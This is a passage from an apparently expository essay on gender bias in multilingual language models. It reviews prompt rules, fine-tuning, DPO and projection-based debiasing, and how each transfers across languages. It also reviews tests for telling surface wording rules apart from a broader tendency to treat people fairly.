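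The prompts also had side effects on ordinary sentences. With the moral prompt, Llama 3.3 70B's BLEU score fell from 55.9 to 50.4 on sentences about men and from 51.4 to 45.0 on sentences about women. Although the prompts asked for fairness, they reduced the share of women whose job titles appeared in the feminine with Mistral and Llama 3.3 70B.

### What the rule should require

A developer applying the rule to a model has to decide which wording counts as fair, and speakers disagree. The European Parliament's guidelines recommend neutral language. Doyen and Todirascu note that French speakers tend to object less to neutral wording than to forms such as *professeur·e*, because it uses existing words and spellings. Neutral wording also includes people who are neither men nor women, which paired forms do not.

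Others want the text to make women and non-binary people visible. Paired forms and spellings such as *Politiker\*innen* do this for women. The survey by Brohmer and colleagues gives some support for this, since people named more women after paired forms than after a request with no gendered noun. Supporters of new pronouns make a similar argument for non-binary people, whom neutral wording includes but doesn't mention. Savoldi and colleagues, who study neutralisation, present it as one option among several, not as a standard for everyone.

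Several language authorities discourage the new forms, including the Real Academia Española for Spanish, the Council for German Orthography and Quebec's office for the French language. The Spanish academy has argued that using the masculine for a mixed group loses no information about the people in it. In most of the reading experiments, though, many readers of a masculine generic think first of men.

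In 2022 the city of Buenos Aires banned gender-neutral endings such as *-e*, *-x* and *-@* in schools up to secondary level. In 2024 Bavaria banned asterisks, colons and similar marks inside words in its schools, universities and public authorities, but it still allows paired forms and neutral nouns. An instruction to "write inclusively" in German could therefore produce a text that a Bavarian official is not allowed to send.

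Many of the native speakers Sitaram and colleagues consulted raised practical objections. Croatian and Spanish speakers thought neutral wording would produce malformed sentences, and a Hebrew speaker wrote that a dot or dash inside a word could disrupt reading. Others expected people to reject the changes as political correctness. However, Greek and Ukrainian speakers reported that neutral constructions were becoming more common than masculine-only wording.

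Resistance to neutral forms can fade. Some Swedish media banned the neutral pronoun *hen* in 2012, but within a few years the Swedish Academy had added it to its dictionary. However, Swedish needed only one new pronoun, whereas Spanish would also need new articles, nouns and adjectives, so the Swedish example may not be a good guide to Spanish.

Under Microsoft's German rules, the model should use neutral nouns where possible, and it may use the asterisk only if there is no neutral alternative and the user has already used one. This compromise avoids imposing a disputed spelling on people who dislike it. But the rules don't provide a form for cases where there is no neutral noun and the user hasn't used an asterisk.

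## Changing the model instead of its output

A rule about wording, such as a ban on "he" and "she", depends on the forms each language offers. Changing the model's weights or internal representations might avoid this dependence, if the model handles gender similarly in every language. A developer could then reduce bias once, in English, and see the effect in Spanish and Hebrew. Experiments partly support this idea. Reducing stereotyping in English often reduces it in other languages too, but usually by less, and it sometimes makes the model worse at writing those languages. Removing stereotypes can also leave the masculine default in place or strengthen it.

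### Fine-tuning and preference optimisation

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of texts. To reduce bias, developers choose texts that put men and women in the same roles. One such dataset, Panda, contains about 98,000 pairs of English sentences. The second sentence in each pair changes the gender, ethnicity or age of the people mentioned, for example by turning "women like shopping" into "men like shopping". Training on the changed sentences makes them more probable relative to the stereotyped versions.

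Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one wanted and one unwanted. The most common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts the weights to minimise:

loss = −log σ( β [ log (*p*(wanted) / *p*₀(wanted)) − log (*p*(unwanted) / *p*₀(unwanted)) ] )

Here *p* is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, *p*₀ is the original model's probability, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the wanted answer gains probability relative to the unwanted one. The constant β controls how far the model moves from the original.

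What the model learns depends on the preference pairs it is trained on. In BiasDPO, an English dataset of about 1,100 prompts, one prompt is about gender sensitivity training at work. The preferred answer is that the training is essential, and the rejected one is that it could seem patronising. The model learns an opinion about gender from such a pair, but not when to write the feminine *cansada*. Rescigno and colleagues suggest using their annotated Italian translations as preference pairs, which would train gender agreement directly.

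Fine-tuning can be very effective when the language already has a neutral form. *Translate With Care* (2025) tested which English pronouns translation systems choose in cases designed to reveal gender bias. A version of mBART fine-tuned on similar examples chose a neutral pronoun 93 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent for GPT-4. English already has "they" as a neutral pronoun, so the result is weak evidence about translation into Spanish.

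### Training in English and testing in other languages

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024) ran the broadest test of transfer in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*. They fine-tuned four chat models (Aya 23, Aya Expanse, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B) on English data only, then measured bias in 11 other languages and writing ability in 19. Two of the bias tests, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, compare the probabilities of paired sentences. The third, MBBQ, asks multiple-choice questions, some of which the model should answer by saying it doesn't have enough information.

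Fine-tuning on Panda reduced bias in the other languages on all three tests in nearly every case. For Llama 3.1, gender bias on StereoSet fell in all six languages, including Korean and Turkish. DPO with the BiasDPO pairs reduced bias on every test only for the two Aya models, which their developer had trained on 23 languages. The Panda set is almost 90 times as large as the BiasDPO set, so the comparison doesn't show that fine-tuning is the better method. DPO with a larger dataset reduced toxic language in all four models, while fine-tuning on non-toxic text increased it. Llama 3.1's average toxicity score outside English fell from 0.54 to 0.34 with DPO.

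Training on Panda also made the models switch out of the prompt's language much more often, use less varied wording and answer fewer general-knowledge questions correctly. DPO made the Aya models less fluent. Neplenbroek and colleagues conclude that whenever a reduction in bias or toxicity transferred, at least one measure of writing ability got worse. In one of their examples, Llama 3.1 no longer continued a German prompt with toxic text, but it also stopped writing in German.

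Stopping training early might not help, because in Llama 3.1, bias and the ability to stay in the prompt's language both dropped sharply during the first 20 to 30 per cent of training on Panda. Switching languages could also make a model look fairer than it is. An English answer to a Spanish prompt contains few gendered words, so a test that counts masculine forms would show an improvement. Neplenbroek and colleagues avoided a similar problem by scoring toxicity only in text written in the prompt's language.

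### A weak test of grammatical gender

Neplenbroek and colleagues also found that a language's similarity to English in family, geography or syntax did not predict how well the changes transferred. For toxicity, languages with more text in Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, benefited more in every model except the two Aya models. The correlations ranged from −0.30 to −0.60, where a negative value means that more text goes with a larger drop in toxicity. For bias, the amount of text did not consistently predict transfer.

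This does not show that grammatical gender is unimportant. The bias correlations come from CrowS-Pairs, which covers Arabic, Catalan, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Maltese and Spanish besides English. Seven of those eight languages have grammatical gender, so there was almost no variation to analyse. Grammatical gender was also not one of the features, and a general syntactic similarity score could easily hide its effect.

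Gender is also only one of the nine kinds of bias the scores cover. CrowS-Pairs compares the probabilities of finished sentences, so a model could stop preferring the stereotyped sentence and still make agreement errors when it writes, such as *la doctora estaba cansado*.

StereoSet and MBBQ include languages without grammatical gender, but too few to settle the question. On StereoSet, the changes transferred best to Korean, which has no grammatical gender, and French, which does. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2025), a study of Maltese language models, raises a further problem with such tests. Bias measures designed for English treat job titles as having no inherent link to gender, so they can count correct grammar as bias in a language with masculine and feminine job titles.

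### Removing a gender direction

Projection changes the vectors, or lists of numbers, with which a model represents words and sentences. If the vectors for sentences about men differ from those for sentences about women mainly along one direction *g*, a program can remove that part of any vector *v*:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *g*) *g*

Here *g* has length 1, and *v* · *g* measures how far *v* points in the gender direction. After the projection, *v*′ · *g* is zero, so a simple classifier that relies on this direction can no longer distinguish men from women.

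Methods differ in how they find *g*. SentenceDebias takes sentences with gendered words, swaps those words for the other gender's equivalents, and finds the main directions in which the sentence vectors vary. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a classifier to predict gender, removes the direction the classifier used, and repeats with a new classifier.

Early results on transfer between languages were encouraging. Reusens and colleagues list earlier studies that transferred such changes from English to Chinese and across six languages. Their own 2023 experiments used mBERT, a small multilingual model, in English, French, German and Dutch. They found that SentenceDebias worked best, reducing bias by an average of 13 per cent, and that the methods did no worse in the other languages than in English.

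The same techniques had much less effect on a newer model, Aya Expanse 8B. In *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space*, Peng, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that the model's vectors for translated sentences formed separate clusters by language, so a direction found in English may fit the German cluster badly. To bring the languages together, they trained a second network on about 153,000 sentences from TED talks in the same four languages. This network compresses each vector to 128 numbers and is trained to reconstruct from them the vectors of both the original sentence and its translation.

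They then used English data to find the bias direction and removed it from this shared space. The table shows the distance from an unbiased score of 50 per cent, averaged over gender, religion and race, so lower values are better.

| Test language | No change | INLP, original space | INLP, shared space | SentenceDebias, original space | SentenceDebias, shared space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.2 | 13.6 | 7.5 | 11.4 | 10.0 |
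| French | 16.9 | 15.3 | 10.6 | 16.1 | 9.4 |
| German | 11.4 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 11.7 | 6.9 |
| Dutch | 16.1 | 16.7 | 5.8 | 16.1 | 7.8 |

In the original space, projection had little effect outside English and made the German scores slightly worse. In the shared space, the scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 per cent outside English. But these figures come from three samples of only 40 sentence pairs for each kind of bias. The test also again compares probabilities, so it doesn't show whether a model can still write grammatical German after its vectors have been projected into such a low-dimensional space.

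### Erasing gender with data from several languages

A newer projection method can combine data from several languages. Shao, Ziser and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure*, measure how each part of the model's vectors varies with a label *z*, such as a person's gender:

Ω = Σ *x* *z*ᵀ

The sum runs over examples *x* from one or more languages. The program uses a standard decomposition of Ω to find the directions most strongly linked to the label, then removes them. It repeats this for different groups of languages, because directions fitted to all the languages together may miss part of the bias in each.

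In one test, a classifier predicted people's professions from the model's vectors for their biographies. The researchers compared how often it was right for men and for women in the same profession. The table shows the gap in percentage points. The data for the erasure come from different languages.

| Model | Test language | No erasure | Same language only | One other language (average) | Several other languages | All languages |
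|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | German | 27.6 | 27.3 | 25.4 | 25.7 | 25.4 |
| mBERT | French | 22.8 | 19.4 | 22.1 | 22.2 | 19.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | German | 26.8 | 21.6 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 22.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | French | 25.0 | 19.3 | 24.6 | 24.5 | 21.3 |
| Mistral 7B | German | 23.3 | 23.3 | 23.8 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Mistral 7B | French | 23.1 | 18.2 | 21.9 | 21.3 | 18.0 |

Across the six rows, data from the same language reduced the gap by an average of 3.3 points, compared with 0.6 for data from one other language and 0.9 for data from several other languages. Most of the benefit depended on having data in the language itself. The classifier's overall accuracy hardly changed.

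Shao and colleagues suggest that grammatical gender is one of the obstacles. They also tested hate-speech detection with mBERT, comparing results across groups of authors. When the erasure used only other languages, the gap between age groups narrowed in four of five languages, but the gap between men and women narrowed only in English and Portuguese and widened in Spanish, Italian and Polish.

Their explanation is plausible, because a Polish or Spanish author's verbs and adjectives often reveal their gender in ways a model can't learn from English data. But Portuguese also has grammatical gender, and its gap shrank the most, from 12.0 to 6.8 points. There were only about 800 Portuguese training examples, and the researchers did not test the explanation separately.

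Liang and colleagues also found that training on several languages at once helped. Their combined method with full fine-tuning reduced the average distance from an unbiased gender score across their four languages from 4.7 points in mBERT and 7.0 in XLM-R to below 2.7 in both. On a second measure, updating only a small part of each model usually worked better than updating all of it.

### When the gender direction includes grammar

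In English, a gender direction mostly captures facts and stereotypes about people. In Spanish, it also captures the grammatical gender of nouns, because the same articles and adjective endings go with *la doctora* ("the female doctor") and *la mesa* ("the table"). Removing the direction can weaken information that the model needs for agreement.

A simplified example with two numbers per word shows the problem. The first number represents the noun's class and the second its social associations, with positive values for masculine and negative for feminine. *Mesa* is feminine but has no stereotype, so its vector is (−1, 0). Suppose a developer compares sentences about men and women and finds a direction that mixes the two, *s* = (0.6, 0.8). Removing it changes *mesa* to (−0.64, 0.48). The word has lost about a third of its grammatical signal and acquired a masculine association.

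The developer can avoid this by first removing the grammatical direction *g* = (1, 0) from *s*:

*s*′ = *s* − (*s* · *g*) *g* = (0, 0.8)

Rescaling *s*′ to length 1 and removing each word's component along it leaves *mesa* unchanged. A stereotyped word such as *secretaria* moves from (−1, −0.5) to (−1, 0), so it stays feminine but loses the stereotype.

This works only if the developer can measure *g* separately. In *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, Xiao and Li (2026) did so using almost 6,000 Spanish and 6,000 French nouns for things, which have a class but no referential gender. They subtracted the average vector of the feminine nouns from that of the masculine nouns. This method worked better overall than two kinds of trained classifier.

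Even nouns for things have social associations. Xiao and Li give the example of Spanish texts, which often link *luna* ("moon") to softness and *sol* ("sun") to strength. In *What an Elegant Bridge*, Mihaylov and Shtedritski asked models to describe nouns with adjectives and found similar biases in different gendered languages. To limit such associations, Xiao and Li put each noun into short, neutral template sentences, which usually gave a cleaner grammatical direction than sentences from Wikipedia.

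Removing this direction eliminated 96 to 99 per cent of the measured difference between masculine and feminine words for things, but preserved 76 to 92 per cent of the difference between pairs of job titles such as *actor* and *actriz*. The two signals can therefore be largely separated, although less cleanly in French than in Spanish.

Xiao and Li removed grammatical gender to measure social bias more accurately. A model that writes Spanish instead needs to keep grammatical gender and lose the stereotype. Xiao and Li tested only masked models such as mBERT, so their results don't show whether a model that writes Spanish would still make its words agree in gender.

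### Debiased translation into German, Hebrew and Russian

Translation shows the damage more directly. *Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks* (2024) applied INLP and two other projection methods to OPUS-MT. Removing gender from the vectors of every word piece in the vocabulary garbled the translations. When only the vectors for job titles were changed, the translations remained usable and had the right gender somewhat more often.

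The test used 1,584 WinoMT sentences about people in jobs stereotypically associated with the other gender. The best results came from changing only the job titles that the model stores as a single piece.

| Target language | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Job titles stored as one piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 57.7% | 61.9% | 83% |
| Hebrew | 45.6% | 48.4% | 65% |
| Russian | 41.0% | 41.2% | 59% |

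The paper suggests that Russian benefited least because it has many word forms, which leave fewer job titles as single tokens. This is a guess based on only three languages, but block lists also work poorly when a model builds words from several tokens. The effect of changing the model may therefore still depend on how a language forms its words.

The gains were also small in absolute terms. The researchers checked by hand the results for the method and setting that altered the most translations. This combination changed 184 sentences and corrected the gender of the job title in 32 per cent of those, or fewer than 4 per cent of all test sentences.

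### Keeping the gender that the text states

A translation model should choose a doctor's gender from cues in the text, such as "she", and not from the stereotype that doctors are men. In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) tried to separate these two signals. They collected the model's internal vectors for 219 job titles that have a gender stereotype but no fixed gender, and for 13 word pairs whose meaning includes gender, such as "king" and "queen".

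Their starting point is a method called LEACE, which looks for the smallest change *P* to the vectors *x* that removes any linear relationship with an unwanted signal *z*:

minimise the average of ‖*Px* − *x*‖², subject to Cov(*Px*, *z*) = 0

Limisiewicz and colleagues build this change into the weights of about a third of the model's layers. They leave alone the few directions that carry a lot of factual gender and relatively little stereotype. In a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, they kept between 12 and 22 directions per layer and erased several hundred. The edit removed about 99 per cent of the measured link to stereotypes, but also 54 to 69 per cent of the link to factual gender.

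To see the effect on English text, they modelled the difference between the probabilities of "he" and "she" after a word as

difference = *a* × stereotype + *b* × factual gender + constant

Erasing without protection cut the influence of stereotypes, *a*, from 0.244 to 0.098, but it also halved the influence of factual gender, *b*, from 0.322 to 0.159. With protection, *a* fell to 0.119 and *b* to 0.206, so the model kept more of the gender information it needed but also slightly more stereotyping.

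For translation, the researchers edited ALMA-R, a 13-billion-parameter model, using prompts in one language, then tested it in others. An English prompt makes the model choose between pronouns, while a German one makes it choose between *der* and *die*. The table gives the stereotype gap and then the masculine–feminine gap on WinoMT. Ideally, both would be zero.

| Language of the editing prompts | German | Czech | Russian |
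|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 30.5 / 3.7 | 26.3 / 2.1 | 10.2 / 25.7 |
| English | 28.5 / 11.1 | 21.2 / 7.9 | 7.0 / 31.4 |
| German | 14.4 / 3.3 | 15.1 / 21.6 | 4.0 / 31.3 |
| Czech | 24.3 / 6.2 | 17.2 / 14.6 | 3.9 / 32.0 |
| All three | 24.0 / 8.1 | 18.7 / 23.2 | 1.3 / 33.4 |

(The paper's main results give a stereotype gap of 22.6 for German after editing with German prompts, apparently in the same setting, so the 14.4 may be too favourable.)

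Every edit reduced stereotyping in every language, including Russian, even though none of the prompts were in Russian. English prompts had the weakest effect in all three languages. In Czech, German prompts worked slightly better than Czech ones.

But almost every edit widened the gap between masculine and feminine accuracy. In Czech, German prompts reduced the stereotype gap by 11 points but increased the masculine–feminine gap by almost 20. This is probably because the edited model relies less on stereotypes but is also less sensitive to "she", so it defaults to the masculine more often. Protecting more factual gender reduced the Czech gap from 14.6 to 7.2 points, though in German the same setting tipped the balance 10 points towards the feminine.

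Editing also lowered general translation quality, almost entirely in translation out of English. Scores on COMET, an automatic quality metric, fell from 86.7 to 85.1 for translation into German and from 89.7 to 88.5 for translation into Czech. Scores for translation from these languages into English changed by at most 0.1. The edits seem to reduce quality more when the model has to produce gendered forms, although the researchers did not check whether agreement errors caused the drop.

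### Gender features that languages share

Edits could hardly transfer between languages if a model stored gender separately for each one. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for shared features in Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal vectors into many features, only a few of them active at a time. They identified the features that most influenced a simple classifier's ability to recognise grammatical gender in each language.

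The same feature was among the most influential in all 15 of the study's languages with grammatical gender. For gender, number, tense and similar concepts, languages shared up to half of their most important features. When the researchers removed the features shared by at least two languages from Llama 3, the classifiers' average accuracy fell to 61 per cent, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64 per cent. More than 90 per cent of Llama 3's training text is English, so a model evidently doesn't need balanced training data to develop shared grammatical features.

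*Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models* (2022) isolated the gender information in one language, removed the part that another language also used, and measured what remained. It found that languages share only some gender directions. A change based only on English would therefore miss whatever is specific to Spanish.

How much two languages share may depend on their gender systems. Schröter and Basirat (2025), in *Universal Patterns of Grammatical Gender in Multilingual Large Language Models*, studied how far information about grammatical gender carries over between languages. According to Xiao and Li's summary of recent work, this information transfers better between languages with similar gender categories, and language family matters less. This would fit the ALMA-R results, since German and Czech both have masculine, feminine and neuter nouns and English has no noun classes.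 It would also make English a poor language for developing such edits, although most available training data is in English.

Brinkmann and colleagues also changed the shared features while Llama 3 translated between English, French and German. Setting a single gender feature unusually high or low often switched the gender of the translation, for example from a feminine to a masculine pronoun, and rarely affected tense or number. But they had to adjust the strength of the change for each concept and language, and extreme values sometimes made the model repeat one word endlessly. Some features that strongly influenced the classifiers had little effect on what the model wrote. So a developer who has removed gender bias from a model's vectors still has to test the Spanish sentences it writes.

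## What a failure in another language shows about the model

Suppose a model that seems fair in English makes nearly every engineer and doctor a man in Spanish. It is tempting to conclude that the model was never fair and had only followed a rule about English wording. The argument runs as follows:

1. In English, the model treats men and women alike.
2. In Spanish, it does not.
3. A model with a real tendency to treat people fairly would do so in any language it can write.
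4. Its fairness in English therefore came from a rule about English words.

The conclusion is sometimes true. Google's engineers wrote Gmail's ban on "him" and "her" themselves, so we know it was a rule about words. But when developers train a chatbot to avoid biased answers, nobody can look up what the model learned. The argument then depends on how good the tests were and whether anything else could have caused the Spanish failure.

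### What each explanation predicts

A surface constraint is a regularity in output that comes from a rule about particular forms and doesn't apply to other forms. A filter can impose one, or a model can learn one in training, for instance by learning to write "they" for an unnamed engineer while still treating male and female engineers differently. An internalised disposition is a tendency in the model itself to treat people fairly, whatever forms a language uses. The term describes behaviour and doesn't imply that the model has intentions.

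| Test | Surface constraint | Internalised disposition |
|---|---|---|
| English, filter switched off | Bias returns, if the filter was the constraint | Output stays fair |
| English, in a task that needs no gendered words | Men and women get different treatment | Men and women get similar treatment |
| Spanish, gender not stated | The default gender returns, usually masculine | Neutral wording, both versions or a balanced choice |
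| Spanish, gender stated | Stereotypes still influence the gender | The gender matches the text, whatever the job |

A model can have both, such as a weak tendency towards fairness and a strict filter on top of it.

### Models that pass direct tests and fail indirect ones

The argument assumes that the model is fair in English, but whether it appears fair depends on how the tester asks. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first tested GPT-4 directly. When the text didn't answer a question, such as which of two people was bad at something, GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98 per cent of the time.

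They then adapted a test from psychology. The model gets a list of words and must write one of two labels after each. For school subjects and the labels "girl" and "boy", the score is:

bias = (share of "girl" words that are humanities) + (share of "boy" words that are sciences) − 1

A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means a complete one. In one example, GPT-4 labelled seven subjects "girl", five of them humanities, and seven "boy", five of them sciences. That gives a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. All eight models in the study linked science with boys.

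Because this test forces the model to sort words by gender, a model that knows the common stereotypes but never acts on them could still get a high score. Bai and colleagues therefore also tested decisions. They had each model invent profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then asked who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. GPT-4 tended to give Ben the management workshop, although it overwhelmingly rejected the statement that women are bad at managing people. Bias in decisions was weaker and more variable than in word associations, but still statistically significant. The models date from 2023 and 2024.

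Newer models show a similar split. In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, to write persuasive messages, changing only whether the recipient was a woman or a man. Llama 3.3 wrote to a brother that learning a language could be "a game-changer" for their careers, and to a sister that it would be a chance to spend time together. All 13 models wrote more warmly to women and more directly to men.

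A filter for gendered words would miss nearly all of these differences. When the researchers replaced words such as "man" and "woman" in Llama 3.3's messages with neutral ones and had GPT-4o rate the messages again, the pattern barely changed (a correlation of 0.99). The difference isn't always unfair, since some people may want a warmer message for their sister, but the user had asked only for a persuasive one.

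Pauli and colleagues also had GPT-5 mini reply in 16 languages to requests written in English. The differences mostly went in the same direction in every language. The gap in Chinese was significantly larger than in every other language except English, so English was not especially fair on this measure. A tester who counted pronouns in English but examined tone in Spanish would have mistaken a difference between the tests for a difference between the languages.

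*Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues, 2026) reports direct and indirect tests in English and Spanish. When asked directly, all seven models said that transgender and cisgender patients should get equal treatment. In a word-pairing test, they mostly paired negative words with "transgender" in both languages. When the models had to give one appointment to one of two patients, most favoured cisgender patients for gynaecology, and the OpenAI and Gemini models favoured transgender patients for HIV testing and mental health care. The bias shrank but did not disappear when both patients had equally urgent symptoms. The study concerns a different kind of bias from the choice between *doctor* and *doctora*, but it shows that a model can give fair answers and make biased choices within a single language. A failure in Spanish may therefore reveal a bias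 that was already present in English.

### The rule did not cover the words

A ban on *él* and *ella* misses the masculine pronoun in *¿Quieres conocerlo?*, for example. If the bias disappears once the developer adds the missing forms, the incomplete list explains why the constraint failed, but not why the model needed one.

To find out whether the filter is what balances the English output, the developer has to switch it off in English. If the output stays balanced, the filter was contributing nothing there. Gmail's unfiltered model is already known to be biased in English, because its biased suggestions were the reason for the ban.

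When a model has learned the rule in training, researchers have no filter to switch off, so they need English tasks that the rule is unlikely to cover, such as the persuasive messages.

### Grammar left no neutral answer

Spanish often forces a choice of gender, so a single *El doctor estaba cansado* is no evidence of bias. A few hundred such sentences are better evidence, because a fair model would not choose the masculine almost every time. Testers can also use sentences with an easy neutral wording, or languages whose grammar doesn't force a choice.

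Grammar appears to be only part of the explanation. In mGeNTE, models often wrote gendered translations where professional translators had found neutral ones. *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) tested four models in Persian, which has no grammatical gender and no separate words for "he" and "she". All four linked professions, academic subjects, colours and sports with men or women more strongly in Persian than in English.

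The World Bank study mentioned earlier, *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, lets readers compare four local languages. The researchers asked eight models who usually performs each of 22 roles, such as cook or engineer. Then, without mentioning gender, they asked for scripts about a person in that role. Not every model ran in every language. The table converts the average scores to percentages, where 100 would mean only men.

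| Country and prompt language | Asked directly | Writing scripts |
|---|---|---|
| India, English | 46.6% | 51.3% |
| India, Hindi | 50.5% | 84.4% |
| Kenya, English | 44.9% | 51.3% |
| Kenya, Swahili | 46.6% | 62.4% |
| Nigeria, English | 43.0% | 51.3% |
| Nigeria, Yoruba | 39.1% | 71.9% |
| Nigeria, Hausa | 40.8% | 50.3% |

The English figures for scripts are identical, apparently because the study pooled them across countries. Hindi and Hausa have masculine and feminine gender, and Swahili and Yoruba do not. The scripts skewed male in Hindi, Yoruba and Swahili but not significantly in Hausa, so the skew does not match whether a language has masculine and feminine gender.

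The masculine generic is harder to interpret, because a writer can use it by convention without assuming that the people are men. Doyen and Todirascu (2025), in *Man Made Language Models?*, gave six models requests in French that referred to no specific person. About 28 per cent of the answers contained a masculine generic when the request had none, compared with about 79 per cent when the request had one. Much of the masculine wording may therefore follow the user's. A tester could separate convention from assumption by asking the model to continue the text and name some of the people, then counting the women.

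### The model is weak in the language

A model with poor Spanish could produce masculine forms for reasons unrelated to fairness, such as failing to make words agree. Researchers can check this by giving the model similar tasks that don't involve stereotypes.

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *MBBQ*, built such a check into a multiple-choice test in English, Dutch, Spanish and Turkish. For every question about a stereotyped group, a control question replaces the people with two first names of the same gender. For questions that the text doesn't answer, the bias score is:

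bias = (stereotyped answers − anti-stereotyped answers) / all such questions

Zephyr, a small model from 2023, had a bias score of 0.13 in Spanish, 0.09 in English and 0.04 in Turkish. When the text contained the answer, Zephyr got 82 per cent of questions right in English but 42 per cent in Turkish. Guessing would give 33 per cent. Its low bias score in Turkish therefore probably reflects poor comprehension more than fairness. GPT-3.5, the most accurate model overall, showed no significant difference in bias between the languages.

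The models were generally most biased in Spanish, the only one of the four languages that sorts nouns into masculine and feminine. Grammar may not explain this result, because only about 5 per cent of the questions concerned gender. Most were about age, disability, appearance or wealth.

Weak language ability can hide bias in other tests too. *Contextual StereoSet* (2026) reports stereotype scores near zero in Swahili and Yoruba on items generated directly in those languages, and attributes them to the models' limited ability. Scores on translated items stayed close to the English ones. A developer who relied on the directly generated items could conclude that a model was fairer in Yoruba than in English.

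Weakness in a language can also look like bias. In the GRUFF results, the models mistook *er* for *sie* about as often as the reverse, but a tester who looked only at the women called *er* would see a masculine bias.

### The test or the judge is wrong

Translating a test can change what it measures. The World Bank researchers publish one sample prompt per language, and two of these prompts contain cues that the English lacks. In the Hindi prompt, the script is to be about *ek vyakti* ("a person"). *Vyakti* is grammatically masculine, so the verb is masculine too. The Hausa prompt is about "some Nigerians", in the plural, which can lead to a story with no one main character. The study scored such stories as neutral, which might help explain why Hausa showed no skew. The Yoruba translation also confused "cook" with "police officer".

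The introduction and answer options in the direct questions were always in English, and only the name of the role was in Hindi or Yoruba. The Hindi row therefore compares a mostly English question with a task written entirely in Hindi, so part of the difference between the models' answers and their writing could be due to language.

GPT-4o mini identified the main characters' gender, and it matched two human annotators on 97 per cent of the scripts where both annotators agreed on a man or a woman. But the annotators read English translations. Yoruba has one pronoun for "he" and "she", so a translator may have had to add a gender that the script didn't express. This check could not detect that error, and native speakers would have to read the original scripts to find it. Rerunning the Hindi prompts with a grammatically feminine noun in place of *vyakti* would show how much that word affected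 the results.

The choice of questions can also inflate a score. Liang and Mahmoud (2025), in *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 a machine-translated question test in five languages. When the text contained the answer, they reported gender bias of 0.60 in Arabic, 0.53 in English and 0.51 in French, and high accuracy. Their score is the share of answers that match the stereotype. A mostly accurate model can score above 0.5 only if the stereotyped answer was correct for most of the questions. This may have happened because they used the first 100 questions on each topic instead of a balanced sample.

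A model judge can also misread the output, which was a concern in the Urdu experiments. *StereoTales* (2026), which covers open-ended stories in ten languages, found that language models' judgments differed systematically from people's, depending on the personal attribute. When Pauli and colleagues translated the replies from their 16-language study into English and had the judge rate them again, the size of the gender gap typically changed by 2 to 14 per cent, but by more in some languages, including Vietnamese.

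### Speakers have different expectations

The World Bank researchers surveyed 695 people in the four countries. Respondents in the United States strongly associated secretaries with women, while those in India associated them with men. A test based on American stereotypes would therefore count a Hindi script about a male secretary as anti-stereotypical, even though many Indians would find it ordinary.

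Comparing the output with a local survey addresses this problem. Scripts from the five general-purpose models had a larger share of men than the survey suggested for 19 of the 22 roles. The most extreme case was cooks, 79 per cent of whom were men in the scripts, compared with 16 per cent in the models' direct answers. Local expectations therefore don't explain most of the skew. A survey of who does a job is still not a standard of fairness, since people may want to change the pattern they describe.

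Researchers can also hold expectations constant. Neplenbroek and colleagues kept only stereotypes that native speakers of all four languages recognised, so differences in their results can't come from stereotypes that exist in one culture and not another. However, their test leaves out whatever is specific to Spain or Turkey. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) instead uses 12,000 items drawn from Reddit posts in English, Spanish, French and German. These reflect how people write, but the Spanish posts are not translations of the English ones, so a difference in scores can't be attributed to language alone.

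National differences in gender equality don't seem to explain the gaps in persuasive messages. Pauli and colleagues found no correlation between the size of the gap in a language and an index of gender inequality in the countries where it is spoken, although matching languages to countries is necessarily rough.

### The tendency is real but limited to English

A model might treat people fairly in English, even in unfamiliar tasks and with no filter, but still be biased in Spanish because its fairness training was in English. This explanation contradicts the third step of the argument. A surface constraint would produce the same failure in Spanish, so only further tests in English can distinguish the two explanations. A broader tendency to treat people fairly should still work in an English task without pronouns, where a rule about "he" and "she" should fail.

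Some evidence suggests that a model's biases can be partly specific to a language. In experiments by Neplenbroek and colleagues, training on English data usually reduced bias in other languages too, but not uniformly. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) measured the same associations in several languages and found them stronger in some than in others. The differences were smaller for gender stereotypes than for stereotypes about people from particular regions, though two small Llama models seemed less biased about gender in Russian and Chinese than in English.

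Training text in the language itself also seems to matter. Only one of the eight models in the World Bank study, UlizaLlama3, put more women in its scripts than its direct answers implied. UlizaLlama3 is a Swahili version of Llama 3 that its developer had trained on conversations mostly with pregnant women and new mothers. N-ATLaS, a Nigerian model built on the same base, skewed male. The UlizaLlama3 result was borderline statistically significant, and the researchers tested the model only in Swahili.

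A tendency of this kind would be more than a rule about words, but it would not be an internalised disposition in the full sense, because it wouldn't show in every form a language offers.

### Why success in every language is not proof either

A model that passes in English, Spanish, German and Hebrew may have one general tendency or a separate rule for each language. Prompt rules written for each language, like Microsoft's, can improve the output without changing the model. To tell the difference, a tester needs languages, sentence types and tasks that the engineers didn't prepare for.

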